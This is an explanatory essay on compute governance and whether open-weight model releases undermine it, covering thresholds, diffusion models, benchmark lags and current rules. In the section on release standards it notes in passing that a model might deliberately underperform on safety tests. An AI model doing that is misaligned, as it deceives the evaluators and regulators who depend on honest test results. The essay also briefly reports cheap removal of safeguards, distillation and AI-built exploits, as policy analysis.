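# How compute-governance researchers answer the open-weight objection

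## What compute governance is, and why open weights seem to defeat it

Compute governance means using AI chips, and the data centres that house them, to oversee artificial intelligence. "Compute" is short for computing power. The most capable AI systems need enormous amounts of it, and the chips that supply it are physical objects made by a handful of companies. Governments already subsidise data centres at home, restrict exports of advanced chips and, in some places, put extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computing to build.

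Critics object that much of compute governance stops mattering once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download. A regulator who can find a building full of chips has little hope of finding a file on somebody's hard drive.

### Training, inference and weights

Developers train a model by having a computer work through a huge body of data and keep adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model gives useful outputs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Running a trained model is called inference, and training it a bit further, usually with far less compute, is called fine-tuning. Many companies keep their weights on their own servers and let customers send in queries, while developers of open-weight models put the weights online.

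Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs for a week at its rated speed (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). At that rate, a developer would need roughly 5,300 A100s running for ten weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP, and in practice more, since chips rarely run at full speed.

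The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 as a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer has extra duties. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses "systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A US executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a 10^26 training run would cost about $70 million, on a price assumption they call rather optimistic. They defend thresholds only as an "initial filter" to pick out models worth a closer look, after which tests of the model itself should determine most of its developer's duties.

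### The case for governing through chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024) is the fullest statement of the case. Its lead authors were Girish Sastry of OpenAI, Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute, and Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge, with sixteen co-authors. According to a note on the first page, being an author does not imply agreement with every claim. The authors also say that they differ significantly over which of the policies they describe would be desirable, so the paper's claims are not all settled views among compute-governance researchers. Heim wrote the study of thresholds with Leonie Koessler, also of GovAI, and researchers at the institute have discussed particular points in shorter posts on its website.

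Sastry and colleagues observe that models get more capable as developers train them with more compute, and they give four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other inputs to AI.

Compute is detectable. A leading training cluster in 2024 had tens of thousands of chips and drew dozens of megawatts, which is hard to hide, although finding a data centre does not reveal which models it is running. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and two people cannot use the same processing time at once. Inspectors can quantify compute by counting chips and looking up how fast they are. The supply chain is also concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces.

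The authors rate the inputs to training, and the trained model that comes out, on the same four properties:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

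These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the last column already contains most of the open-weight objection. Compute scores high on everything. The trained model, which is what can do harm, is hard to detect and hard to quantify. It scores high only on concentration, presumably because so few organisations can build a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). The "medium" for excludability looks like an average of two very different cases. A company can cut off a customer if it serves the model from its own machines, but not if it has published the weights, so "low" would be a fairer rating for an open-weight model.

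According to Sastry and colleagues, the four properties support three things a government might want to do: visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. Cloud companies could report very large training jobs, for instance. Allocation means influencing who gets to build what, as when a government pays for university researchers' computing time. Enforcement means getting people to follow rules, for example by withholding chips from a firm that breaks them, or by preventing a risky training run from starting until several parties have agreed to it. Sastry and colleagues present these as possibilities at very different stages of readiness.

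### The objection, step by step

The argument against compute governance starts from the fact that model weights are a file, and copying a file costs almost nothing. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the benefits of open models at length, but it also states that a developer can work with download sites to stop further downloads but cannot revoke the copies people already have, which they can pass on directly. When Meta limited who could have its LLaMA 1 model in 2023, people without permission obtained it anyway.

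*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b gets more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Hardly anyone disputes that release is permanent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states this as fact, and Microsoft (2026), in a letter arguing for open weights, concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control".

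A single copy also needs few chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen, while training takes tens of thousands. Inference as a whole uses more compute than training (80 to 90 percent, by an Nvidia estimate they cite), but that total covers all users. Once the weights are public, it can be spread across many separate owners, none of whom has anything a regulator would recognise as a cluster. Smaller models need even fewer chips. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points to free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio, which let people run compressed models on consumer hardware, out of sight of cloud companies that might otherwise have noticed the activity.

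Users can also remove the developer's safeguards from open-weight models. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite studies in which researchers did this for a few hundred dollars or less. The developer's pre-release tests may therefore describe a different model from the one people misuse. Compute thresholds do not catch the change either. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at usually around 1 percent of the original run's compute, and they advise regulators not to count it because downstream developers fine-tune so often that re-measuring each time would be impractical.

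The harm therefore arises where chip rules do not reach, when someone unknown to the developer runs an altered copy on a small amount of hardware. Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments leave small-scale compute alone to protect privacy. That seems right as a matter of civil liberties, but it also means that the objection does not depend on poor enforcement, because compute rules that worked exactly as intended would still not cover this user.

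### What the developer loses

Toh and Jain note that when something goes wrong with a hosted model, the developer can monitor use, limit the rate of queries, spot unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. Once somebody downloads the weights, the developer can do none of these things for that copy. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, accepts that there are many arrangements between fully closed and fully open models, but draws one hard line at the point where the public can download the weights.

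Other parties keep some control over an open-weight model after its release. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish three places where a user might run one: their own machine, a general cloud service, or a company that specialises in hosting models. The specialist host knows which models it is running, so a developer could ask it to watch for abuse, but a private machine has no host to ask. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the main controls remaining after release belong to the platforms that distribute models and the businesses that deploy them. Those controls may be worth using, but they rely on terms of service and identity checks, which a user who already has a copy at home can ignore.

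All this matters more because open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. Zhang cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that they trail by six months to a year. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 with open weights, and even sceptical observers rated it "pretty much on par" with the best publicly available models from early in the year, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds*.

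### Who holds the objection, and how strongly

The open-weight objection tends to cover two claims. The weak version is that releasing a model's weights ends the leverage compute gives over *that model*. The strong version is that release ends the leverage altogether, because there is little point in controlling who may train a near-frontier model if anyone can have one for free.

The most systematic account is Kembery's (2024) Cambridge master's dissertation, *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*. Kembery argues that current policy rests on a "Big Compute" picture, in which the dangerous models are few, expensive and trained on large clusters that officials can track. Open weights are one of five developments that weaken this picture, alongside smaller models, hidden models, cheap ways of improving old models, and computing spread over many sites. As a result, governments cannot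 see who has a given capability, have far more people and models to police, and cannot reverse a release. Kembery suggests thinking of a high-water mark instead of a frontier, since older, less capable models remain available. Kembery still thinks compute will probably remain an important tool for governing the largest models.

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues more narrowly that rules based on training compute suit the companies that train the most advanced models but offer "fewer levers over the ecosystem of smaller open-weight models" that people adapt and run on ordinary machines. This is roughly the weak version of the objection. Much of the remedy Gomes proposes consists of building safeguards into chips, which is another kind of compute governance.

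Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, comes closest to the strong version of the objection. In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), he wrote that Chinese labs could download leading models, "negating the effectiveness of chip export controls", since a lab has no need to train what it can get for free. (Strong open-weight models now also flow out of China, and according to an article at Just Security, their spread is far harder to contain than physical supply chains.) Scharre still calls training compute a promising basis for regulation if current trends continue, and recommends pairing it with controls on the trained models.

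In their recommendations, all three critics stop short of the strong version of the objection, that open weights remove all leverage. They have good reason to, because the ease of copying a model is not enough to establish it. Publishing one model does not give the public the next one, which somebody still has to train. To conclude that all leverage is gone, a critic needs a further premise, perhaps that the models already released are as dangerous as models will get, or that training will soon be so cheap that anyone can produce the next ones. The first is hard to believe given the pace of progress. The second is a serious possibility and depends on how quickly training costs fall.

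The weak version is much easier to defend, and the people it is aimed at largely accept it. Sastry and colleagues concede in a footnote that their approach will work less well on small deployments, especially where anyone can obtain the weights. They qualify this slightly, since information about compute can still show who has the most capacity for inference, and a group that wanted to run a hundred thousand copies of a published model would still need a data centre. They make no such claim about a small user with one copy, and they treat the difficulty of finding that user as a reason to regulate the development of models as well as their use.

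## The reply: oversight comes before release

The reply to the open-weight objection, pieced together from several passages, is that nobody can take back a published model, so any check has to happen before release, and that watching large-scale compute is the most practical way to find out in time which models need checking. Most of this argument comes from Sastry and colleagues' section on whether governments should regulate how developers build AI models or how people use them. Their appendix comparing chips with uranium adds a step, and Heim and Koessler supply another when they explain what regulators can learn from training compute.

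### Why rules on use are not enough

Governments mostly regulate products at the point of sale or use, for instance by banning products that fail a standard or making manufacturers pay for the harm their products cause. Sastry and colleagues expect similar rules for AI but doubt that these could prevent the worst harms.

As critics point out, officials cannot find every copy of a published model. Keeping the weights private does not fully solve this problem, since hackers or a dishonest employee could steal them. The thieves might be criminals or hostile states, who are hard to monitor and have less to fear from the law.

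A small deployment can also do a lot of damage. A regulator with limited staff might watch only the most widely used models, or those with access to critical infrastructure. But if one person used a model to design a new pathogen, the design could spread far beyond the computer that produced it. Sastry and colleagues say the same of computer viruses, and of future models that might copy themselves from machine to machine. Some of these harms could start inside the company that built the model, before it had any outside users.

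Compute-governance researchers conclude that governments must also regulate AI development, which requires tracking its inputs. Compute is the easiest input to track. The researchers point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers the ingredients of chemical weapons for similar reasons.

Sastry and colleagues accept the open-weight objection that regulators cannot control copies of a published model. They conclude that regulators should therefore act while the developer still has the only copy.

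Sastry and colleagues would use compute-based controls only where prevention is justified, mainly for harms so large that nobody could compensate the victims afterwards. Their argument therefore offers little help against fake sexual images made with open-weight models.

### Where the comparison with uranium breaks down

Sastry and colleagues compare training a model with enriching uranium. Both put a scarce physical input through a slow, expensive process that outsiders can monitor, and both products have peaceful and dangerous uses. Nuclear inspectors use serial numbers, remote monitoring and site visits to follow the material from the mine to the enrichment plant, and Sastry and colleagues suggest that something similar might work for chips. Chips would be easier to monitor in one respect, because some steps in their supply chain have only one manufacturer, while the dual-use goods that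 the Nuclear Suppliers Group oversees have between 6 and 59 each. But chips are harder to detect at a border because they are not radioactive.

The comparison fails because model weights can be easily copied. A thief who takes enough enriched uranium for one bomb can make only one, and everyone else still needs an enrichment plant. A published bomb design often does not help a country much, because the country still lacks the material. Model weights are the product of the expensive process, like enriched uranium, but they are as easy to copy as a design.

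Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that published weights would let someone with moderate expertise skip the compute needed for training. They take this as a reason to put controls in place before powerful weights are widely available.

That conclusion follows, but it also makes regulating open-weight models harder than regulating nuclear technology. The researchers themselves say that nuclear rules developed over decades, largely in response to crises. Regulators of open-weight models would have much less room to learn from their mistakes, since a single bad release by any developer makes the model permanently available to everyone.

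### What officials can know before training

Officials therefore need something they can measure before the model exists. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute meets this need. Developers plan large runs carefully because of the cost, and they can estimate the total from the model's design and the amount of training data. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

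Training a model with one trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens (words and word fragments) would take about 10^26 FLOP.

Outsiders can also check the figure. Most AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which bill by the chip-hour, so they already know roughly how much compute each customer uses. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of these companies as intermediaries between developers and regulators, separately covers verifying who the customer is, classifying the work and adding up the compute.

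Sastry and colleagues think a provider could often classify work as training or inference without looking at the customer's data. A cluster that serves users has constant internet traffic, while a training cluster mostly reads data stored on site. They also warn that a regulator's records of large training runs would be an attractive target for spies.

The outside check is weaker when the developer owns its data centres. Sastry and colleagues list Meta, which has published the weights of many of its models, among the companies that own their compute. No independent cloud company could confirm Meta's figures, so a regulator would have to trust them or inspect the site.

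Capabilities are much harder to know in advance. Testers can examine a model only during or after training, and Heim and Koessler consider forecasts of its capabilities highly unreliable. Some other measures come later still. User counts come too late for an open-weight model because regulators can count users only after deployment, as Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a defence of thresholds in an AI news publication, points out.

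### The initial filter and Hooker's criticism

Heim and Koessler's initial filter follows the general rule that a crude measure should trigger only light, provisional duties, while burdensome or restrictive ones should depend on something more precise. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would notify the government, test the model and take a few precautions, such as protecting the weights from theft. It could drop any precautions that the tests showed to be unnecessary. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before starting a full risk assessment.

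Some filter is necessary because there are far too many models to test them all. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels-based Centre for Future Generations, puts the number of text-generation models on Hugging Face at more than 200,000. According to Transformer, running expensive tests on every new model would put many startups out of business and would mostly waste time.

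The best-known critic of the filter is the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who worked at the AI company Cohere at the time. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. Small models now often beat much larger ones. Falcon, with 180 billion weights, did worse than a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion. On one public leaderboard, the average top score among models with fewer than 13 billion weights roughly doubled in two years, from 39 to 77 percent. (The number of weights is not the same as training compute, since a developer can train a small model on more data, so these comparisons somewhat overstate the case.)

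Hooker also observes that a FLOP count does not reflect what developers do to a model after the main training run. Two models trained with equal compute look equally risky even if only one has had safety training. Letting a model reason for longer when it answers can also improve it greatly without adding any training compute. And since researchers cannot reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale, Hooker sees no scientific basis for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. The dispute continues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which repeats much of this criticism and adds that developers can stay below a threshold by reusing existing models or by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs.

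Heim and Koessler concede most of this. They call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk" and cite Hooker for it. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk, but each link is loose. They argue that a first filter can be crude if better tests follow it. They also doubt that improvements made after training will move a model several generations ahead, and suggest that regulators could allow a roughly tenfold safety margin.

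This is a good answer for models that the filter catches unnecessarily, because catching them only wastes some testing. The number of models it catches could become a burden, though. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028.

This reply is weaker for dangerous models that fall below the threshold, because they may never reach the second stage. A developer who discovers the danger later can withdraw a hosted model but not an open-weight one, so the reply depends more on the threshold catching dangerous models than the general case for thresholds does.

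Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a moving one, examining the top 5 to 10 percent of models on an index of several risk measures. That would adapt better to small but capable models. But Hooker bases the ranking on annual reports, so a regulator who waited for them would often be ranking models that people had already downloaded.

### One training run, from plan to release

Suppose a company plans to train an open-weight model with 10^26 FLOP on Nvidia H100 chips. Sastry and colleagues put the chip's peak speed at 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and assume that a training run achieves 30 percent of it. The run then needs:

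10^26 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14 × 0.3) ≈ 3.4 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 94 million chip-hours

To finish in 90 days, the company needs about 43,000 chips. They would draw roughly 55 megawatts even before cooling, going by the power figures that Sastry and colleagues use. One copy of the finished model might run on a few dozen. At Heim and Koessler's assumed price of $1.80 per chip-hour, the run would cost around $170 million. (Their own estimate of $70 million implies that each chip does more than twice as much useful work per hour.)

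The company knows from its plans that the run will cross a 10^26 threshold, probably well in advance, since in 2024 even very rich companies waited months or years for large orders of compute. It notifies the regulator (the EU's AI Act allows two weeks), and the cloud company separately reports a very large job. If only one report arrives, the regulator has a reason to ask questions.

The company has to guard the weights closely during the 90 days of training, because a thief could release them before anyone has decided to publish them. Testers can examine unfinished versions during this period. Once training ends, they should try to bring out everything the model can do, and Heim and Koessler recommend fine-tuning it to do this. Fine-tuning is especially important when testing an open-weight model, because its users will be free to fine-tune it too.

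The company then publishes the weights if the tests find nothing alarming. If the tests show that the model would seriously help someone make a biological weapon, the company should keep the weights private, at least until it has a convincing way to reduce the danger.

### From seeing a run to stopping a release

The regulator in this example has known about the model for months but may still have no power to stop the company from publishing it. Although the company needed 43,000 chips to produce the weights, it can release them with only an internet connection.

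Compute thresholds alone therefore cannot stop a dangerous release. Tests have to reveal the danger in time, and somebody needs the legal power to forbid or delay publication. This follows from Heim and Koessler's own position, since a government that used compute only as a first filter could not ban a release merely because the model took 10^26 FLOP to train.

In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a developer may publish the weights of an advanced model. One company can release a model with hardly any evaluation even if another company would consider it too dangerous to release. They report that Meta had just released its most advanced models with open weights and no public assessment against its own safety framework. They propose requiring developers to show that a model is safe enough before releasing its weights, which is the kind of rule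 the reply depends on.

Heim and Koessler warned in 2024 that it is difficult to prove through testing that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Small changes in the wording of a test question can change the result a great deal. Companies can pick the tests that suit them, and a model might deliberately underperform. Regulators might not have the expertise to check the results themselves.

Control over chips might also help enforce a rule on release. Sastry and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could require audit results before letting a developer deploy a model on a large scale. They would prefer regulators to set the conditions, since cloud companies make money from the deployments they approve. This could work well for a company that wants to serve millions of users from rented chips, but not for one that uploads the weights, so for open-weight models the condition would have to apply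 to the training run.

Their most drastic proposal does apply there. Chips would not start a large run until several parties had approved it with cryptographic signatures, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. The researchers call this speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. The parties would also have to decide when people know least about the model, because they would know how much compute the run would use but could not yet test the resulting model.

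A more practical source of pressure is the compute a developer needs for its next model. Sastry and colleagues mention withholding compute as a penalty for past violations, and a company that hopes to stay at the frontier will soon need many chips again. The threat of losing access to them might well deter it from publishing a model that had failed its tests. It would do less to deter a company that already owned its chips or whose government was willing to supply more. The threat also works only where a rule on release exists, because a developer that was free to publish has committed no violation.

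## How long the leverage lasts after release

Compute-governance researchers do not claim that control over chips can keep a capability scarce forever. Sastry and colleagues concede that their approach works less well on small deployments of published models, and they list trends that weaken it for training. Each year, developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of performance, and a dollar buys more operations. Better ways of passing data between sites may also let a developer split one training run across several smaller data centres, which are harder to identify. Such a run would probably still take enormous resources, so decentralised training may help large developers avoid detection more than it helps small developers enter the field.

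Some models never needed a large cluster. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundred times less than models like GPT-4. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute rules could not reliably reach a model of this size if it turned out to be dangerous. The revoked US executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological sequences. But at the chip speed and price in the training example above, such a run would cost only about $170,000, which many university labs could afford.

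The case for lasting leverage therefore rests on large general-purpose models. Matching GPT-4 gets cheaper every year, but building the best model gets more expensive as long as larger training runs keep producing better models. According to Sastry and colleagues, the harm to compute governance depends largely on whether relative or absolute capabilities matter more. A company wants a better model than its rivals have, while a terrorist only needs one that is good enough, even if better ones exist.

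### How capabilities spread without open weights

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model this process with a short formula:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts that money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance p, a measurable score such as prediction error. Both functions improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

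This makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more people can reach it (the "access effect"). It also increases the performance a given budget can buy, so the biggest spenders move ahead too (the "performance effect").

Suppose a large investor trains the first model with a dangerous capability X. An actor with less money, such as a smaller company, cannot yet afford to do the same. Once training becomes more efficient, it can, but by then the large investor has trained a model with a more dangerous capability, Y. Eventually even individuals can afford to train a model with X.

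The formula also gives a rough idea of how long this takes. If budgets stay fixed and everyone benefits equally from new methods, the follower's delay in years is:

T = log(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ log(g)

where g is the factor by which the cost of a given performance falls each year. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that AI chips double in operations per dollar about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the compute needed for image recognition every nine months. Together these make g about 3.6. A company with $10 million would then trail one with $100 million by about 1.8 years, and an individual with $10,000 would trail it by about seven.

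The nine-month halving in image recognition amounts to a 2.5-fold gain per year. Language models need not improve at the same rate, but Moonshot reported roughly the same gain in scaling efficiency between Kimi K2 in July 2025 and Kimi K3 a year later, according to SemiAnalysis.

In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time between a capability's discovery and its spread the "critical period". They conclude that governments can address the most severe risks "at least for a time" by overseeing the largest investors, who will probably encounter new dangers first. They also argue that society should use the critical period to prepare, partly by having leading developers build defences with their stronger models. For instance, a leading model might find holes in software before weaker models can exploit them.

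Pilz and colleagues do not expect this to work everywhere. If models reach a point where extra performance is of little use, followers catch up, although the leaders could still run more copies. Some fields may also favour the attacker. Even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a slightly worse one. For such cases the researchers suggest controls on laboratory equipment and screening of DNA orders. Heim and Pilz also want governments to have ways of delaying the spread, including tighter control over access to compute.

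### What publication does to the critical period

The model assumes that people can use only the capabilities of AI models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues point out that publishing weights breaks this assumption, since everyone else can then use a model without investing in training it. In a shorter version of the paper published in 2025, they still listed this as one of the main limitations, and wrote that releasing an advanced model's weights causes the "full and irreversible diffusion of its capabilities". They recommend giving weights only to responsible researchers.

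This is a large exception. In the example above, the individual with $10,000 would have to wait seven years to train a model with capability X, but could get one after 1.8 years if the $10 million company published its weights. If the leader published its weights, the individual would not have to wait, and there would be no critical period in which to build defences.

Leading developers now mostly keep their best weights private, so the length of the critical period depends on how far the best open-weight developers trail them.

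### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which no model was significantly better. The average lag between the two dates was four months. It rises to six if the open-weight model must score higher than the model it is catching up with. Epoch AI's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

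The true lag is probably longer. Leading companies do not always release their most capable models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

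Hacking ability matters more for the critical period than a general score does. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking ability of two open-weight models from Chinese companies, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

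CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found that GLM-5.2 had similar hacking ability to a closed model from four months earlier and matched the overall capabilities of a model from six months earlier. The newest estimate, from October 2026, puts Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. It appears in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so this estimate does not show that the gap has started to widen again.

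Kimi K3 looks closer to the frontier than any of these figures suggest. It finished just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, and Moonshot published the weights within two weeks of launching it. The gap may be wider on private tests.

All these lags are far shorter than the formula's 1.8 years, even though open-weight developers have much less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than Z.ai and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, combined. Distillation is the most likely way for them to make up some of the difference. By training on a stronger model's outputs, a developer might get close to its broad abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. A fivefold saving would leave a twofold gap,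 for which the formula gives a lag of between six and seven months. That is close to what the testers found, but the inputs are so rough that the match may be luck.

Because followers can distil the leaders' models, the leaders also have some control over the lag that doesn't depend on chips. They can keep their strongest models to themselves or limit them to selected customers. That control may be hard to use, since about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

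Epoch AI's data also show how quickly the compute needed for a given capability has fallen:

| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute (FLOP, estimated) | Score on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 far outscored the original GPT-4 with about a quarter of the compute. It came within two points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the compute, although Epoch AI calls its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative. A regulator using a compute threshold would need to keep lowering it to cover models with the same capability.

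### What defenders can do with half a year

AISI describes the lag as time for people who defend computer systems to prepare. Having a better model than attackers for a few months probably helps defenders find flaws, but finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until users have installed the fix.

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 per release. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. The attacker did not need a model good enough to discover the flaws, because the published fixes showed where they were. A defender with the best model would still have to get repairs to users faster.

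The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* covers a dispute over whether open weights help defenders enough to make up for this. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. The critic seems right about hospitals. Well-staffed software companies may be able to use six months, but many organisations that depend on their products are slow to update.

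A developer can also lengthen the critical period by delaying the release of a model's weights. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai voluntarily held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it. This adds little to a period of half a year.

### Improving a model that is already public

So far, the argument for lasting leverage has assumed that anyone who wants a more dangerous model must pay for another large training run. The strongest objection is that they could instead download a published model and improve it.

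Heim and Koessler put typical fine-tuning at 1 percent of the compute used in the original training run, known as pre-training. At that rate, improving a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would take 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the revoked American one. It would cost about $1.7 million on the assumptions in the earlier example. Heim and Koessler would have regulators count only pre-training compute, so they would not count the fine-tuning.

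Cheap fine-tuning often only removes a model's refusals, and thorough testers can anticipate that by doing the same before release. New abilities added after release are harder to anticipate. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can help a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The tenfold safety margin they suggest would not cover the upper end of that range.

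GLM-5.3 shows how far such improvements can go. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", meaning everything a developer does to a model after pre-training. GLM-5.3 scores more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting security flaws, and Z.ai reports that this ability grew faster than expected. A regulator who counted only pre-training compute would record the same amount for both models. Since the weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, another group with enough skill, data and compute could in principle have made similar improvements without permission.

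How much this weakens the researchers' case depends on the size of the post-training run. Apart from a small robotics model at 200 percent, the most post-training compute that Heim and Koessler found in 2024 was about 14 percent of the compute used in pre-training. For a model pre-trained with 10^26 FLOP, that is 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which alone exceeds the EU's threshold. Developers now teach models to reason partly through large-scale trial and error, and *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that distillation cannot fully replace this. If the best improvements come to need very large runs, developers will need clusters that a regulator can find.

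In that case, however, regulators would have to count post-training compute, against Heim and Koessler's advice. They left it out partly because it added little to the total. A recital in the EU's AI Act already includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation before deployment in the total. Heim and Koessler also objected that nobody can re-measure every small adjustment by every downstream developer. That still seems right, but regulators could address it by counting only large post-training runs.

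Heim and Koessler recommend periodically testing improved versions of a model. That could work for a company like Z.ai, which announces its models, but not for a group that improves a downloaded model in private.

### Compute for running models

A model still needs hardware to run on after its weights are published, which may give governments a second way to control its use. Pilz and colleagues note that access to compute limits how many copies of a model somebody can run, and that cloud companies could help shut down harmful ones. Reasoning models make access to compute more important because they do much more computation for each answer.

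The largest open-weight models are now too big for home computers. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and is a 1.56-terabyte download. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes at least 20 of them to hold the model. The model uses only a small part of its weights at any one time, which reduces the computation but not the memory needed for fast use. Twenty H100s would cost $36 an hour at Heim and Koessler's optimistic price, which most hobbyists couldn't afford but nearly all companies and criminal gangs could.

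Smaller models soon catch up with larger ones. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights and might fit on about five H100s.

Running a model for a long time is also cheap. AISI allowed each model 100 million tokens per attempt at its simulated network attack. At the developers' list prices, a full attempt cost about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A single attempt would not attract a cloud company's attention, but ten thousand attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost $460,000 and might well do so.

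Controlling inference compute therefore works much better for limiting mass campaigns than for preventing a single attack. Pilz and colleagues point out that Amazon's cloud division cut off the social network Parler in 2021, so cloud companies can act against a customer when they want to. But Amazon knew what Parler was, while a company renting out 20 chips would struggle to tell a hospital's chatbot from a hacker's assistant without reading the customer's data.

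## Whether the rules reach developers who publish weights

A regulator who learns about a training run months in advance still needs a law that lets somebody stop the release. Few such laws exist. Most rules with a compute threshold only require developers to disclose information, and the one American rule that restricted exports of model weights did not cover published weights.

### Federal rules in the United States

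Executive Order 14110, the October 2023 order that President Trump later revoked, set the first compute threshold to take effect. It required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to report their plans, their safety test results and how they protected the weights (Federal Register, 2023). Developers who intended to publish their weights also had to report, but they could publish immediately afterward because the order gave officials no power to stop them.

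Owners also had to report any cluster that could perform 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s. The 43,000 chips in the earlier training example would have fallen well short, so officials would have relied on the developer to report the run.

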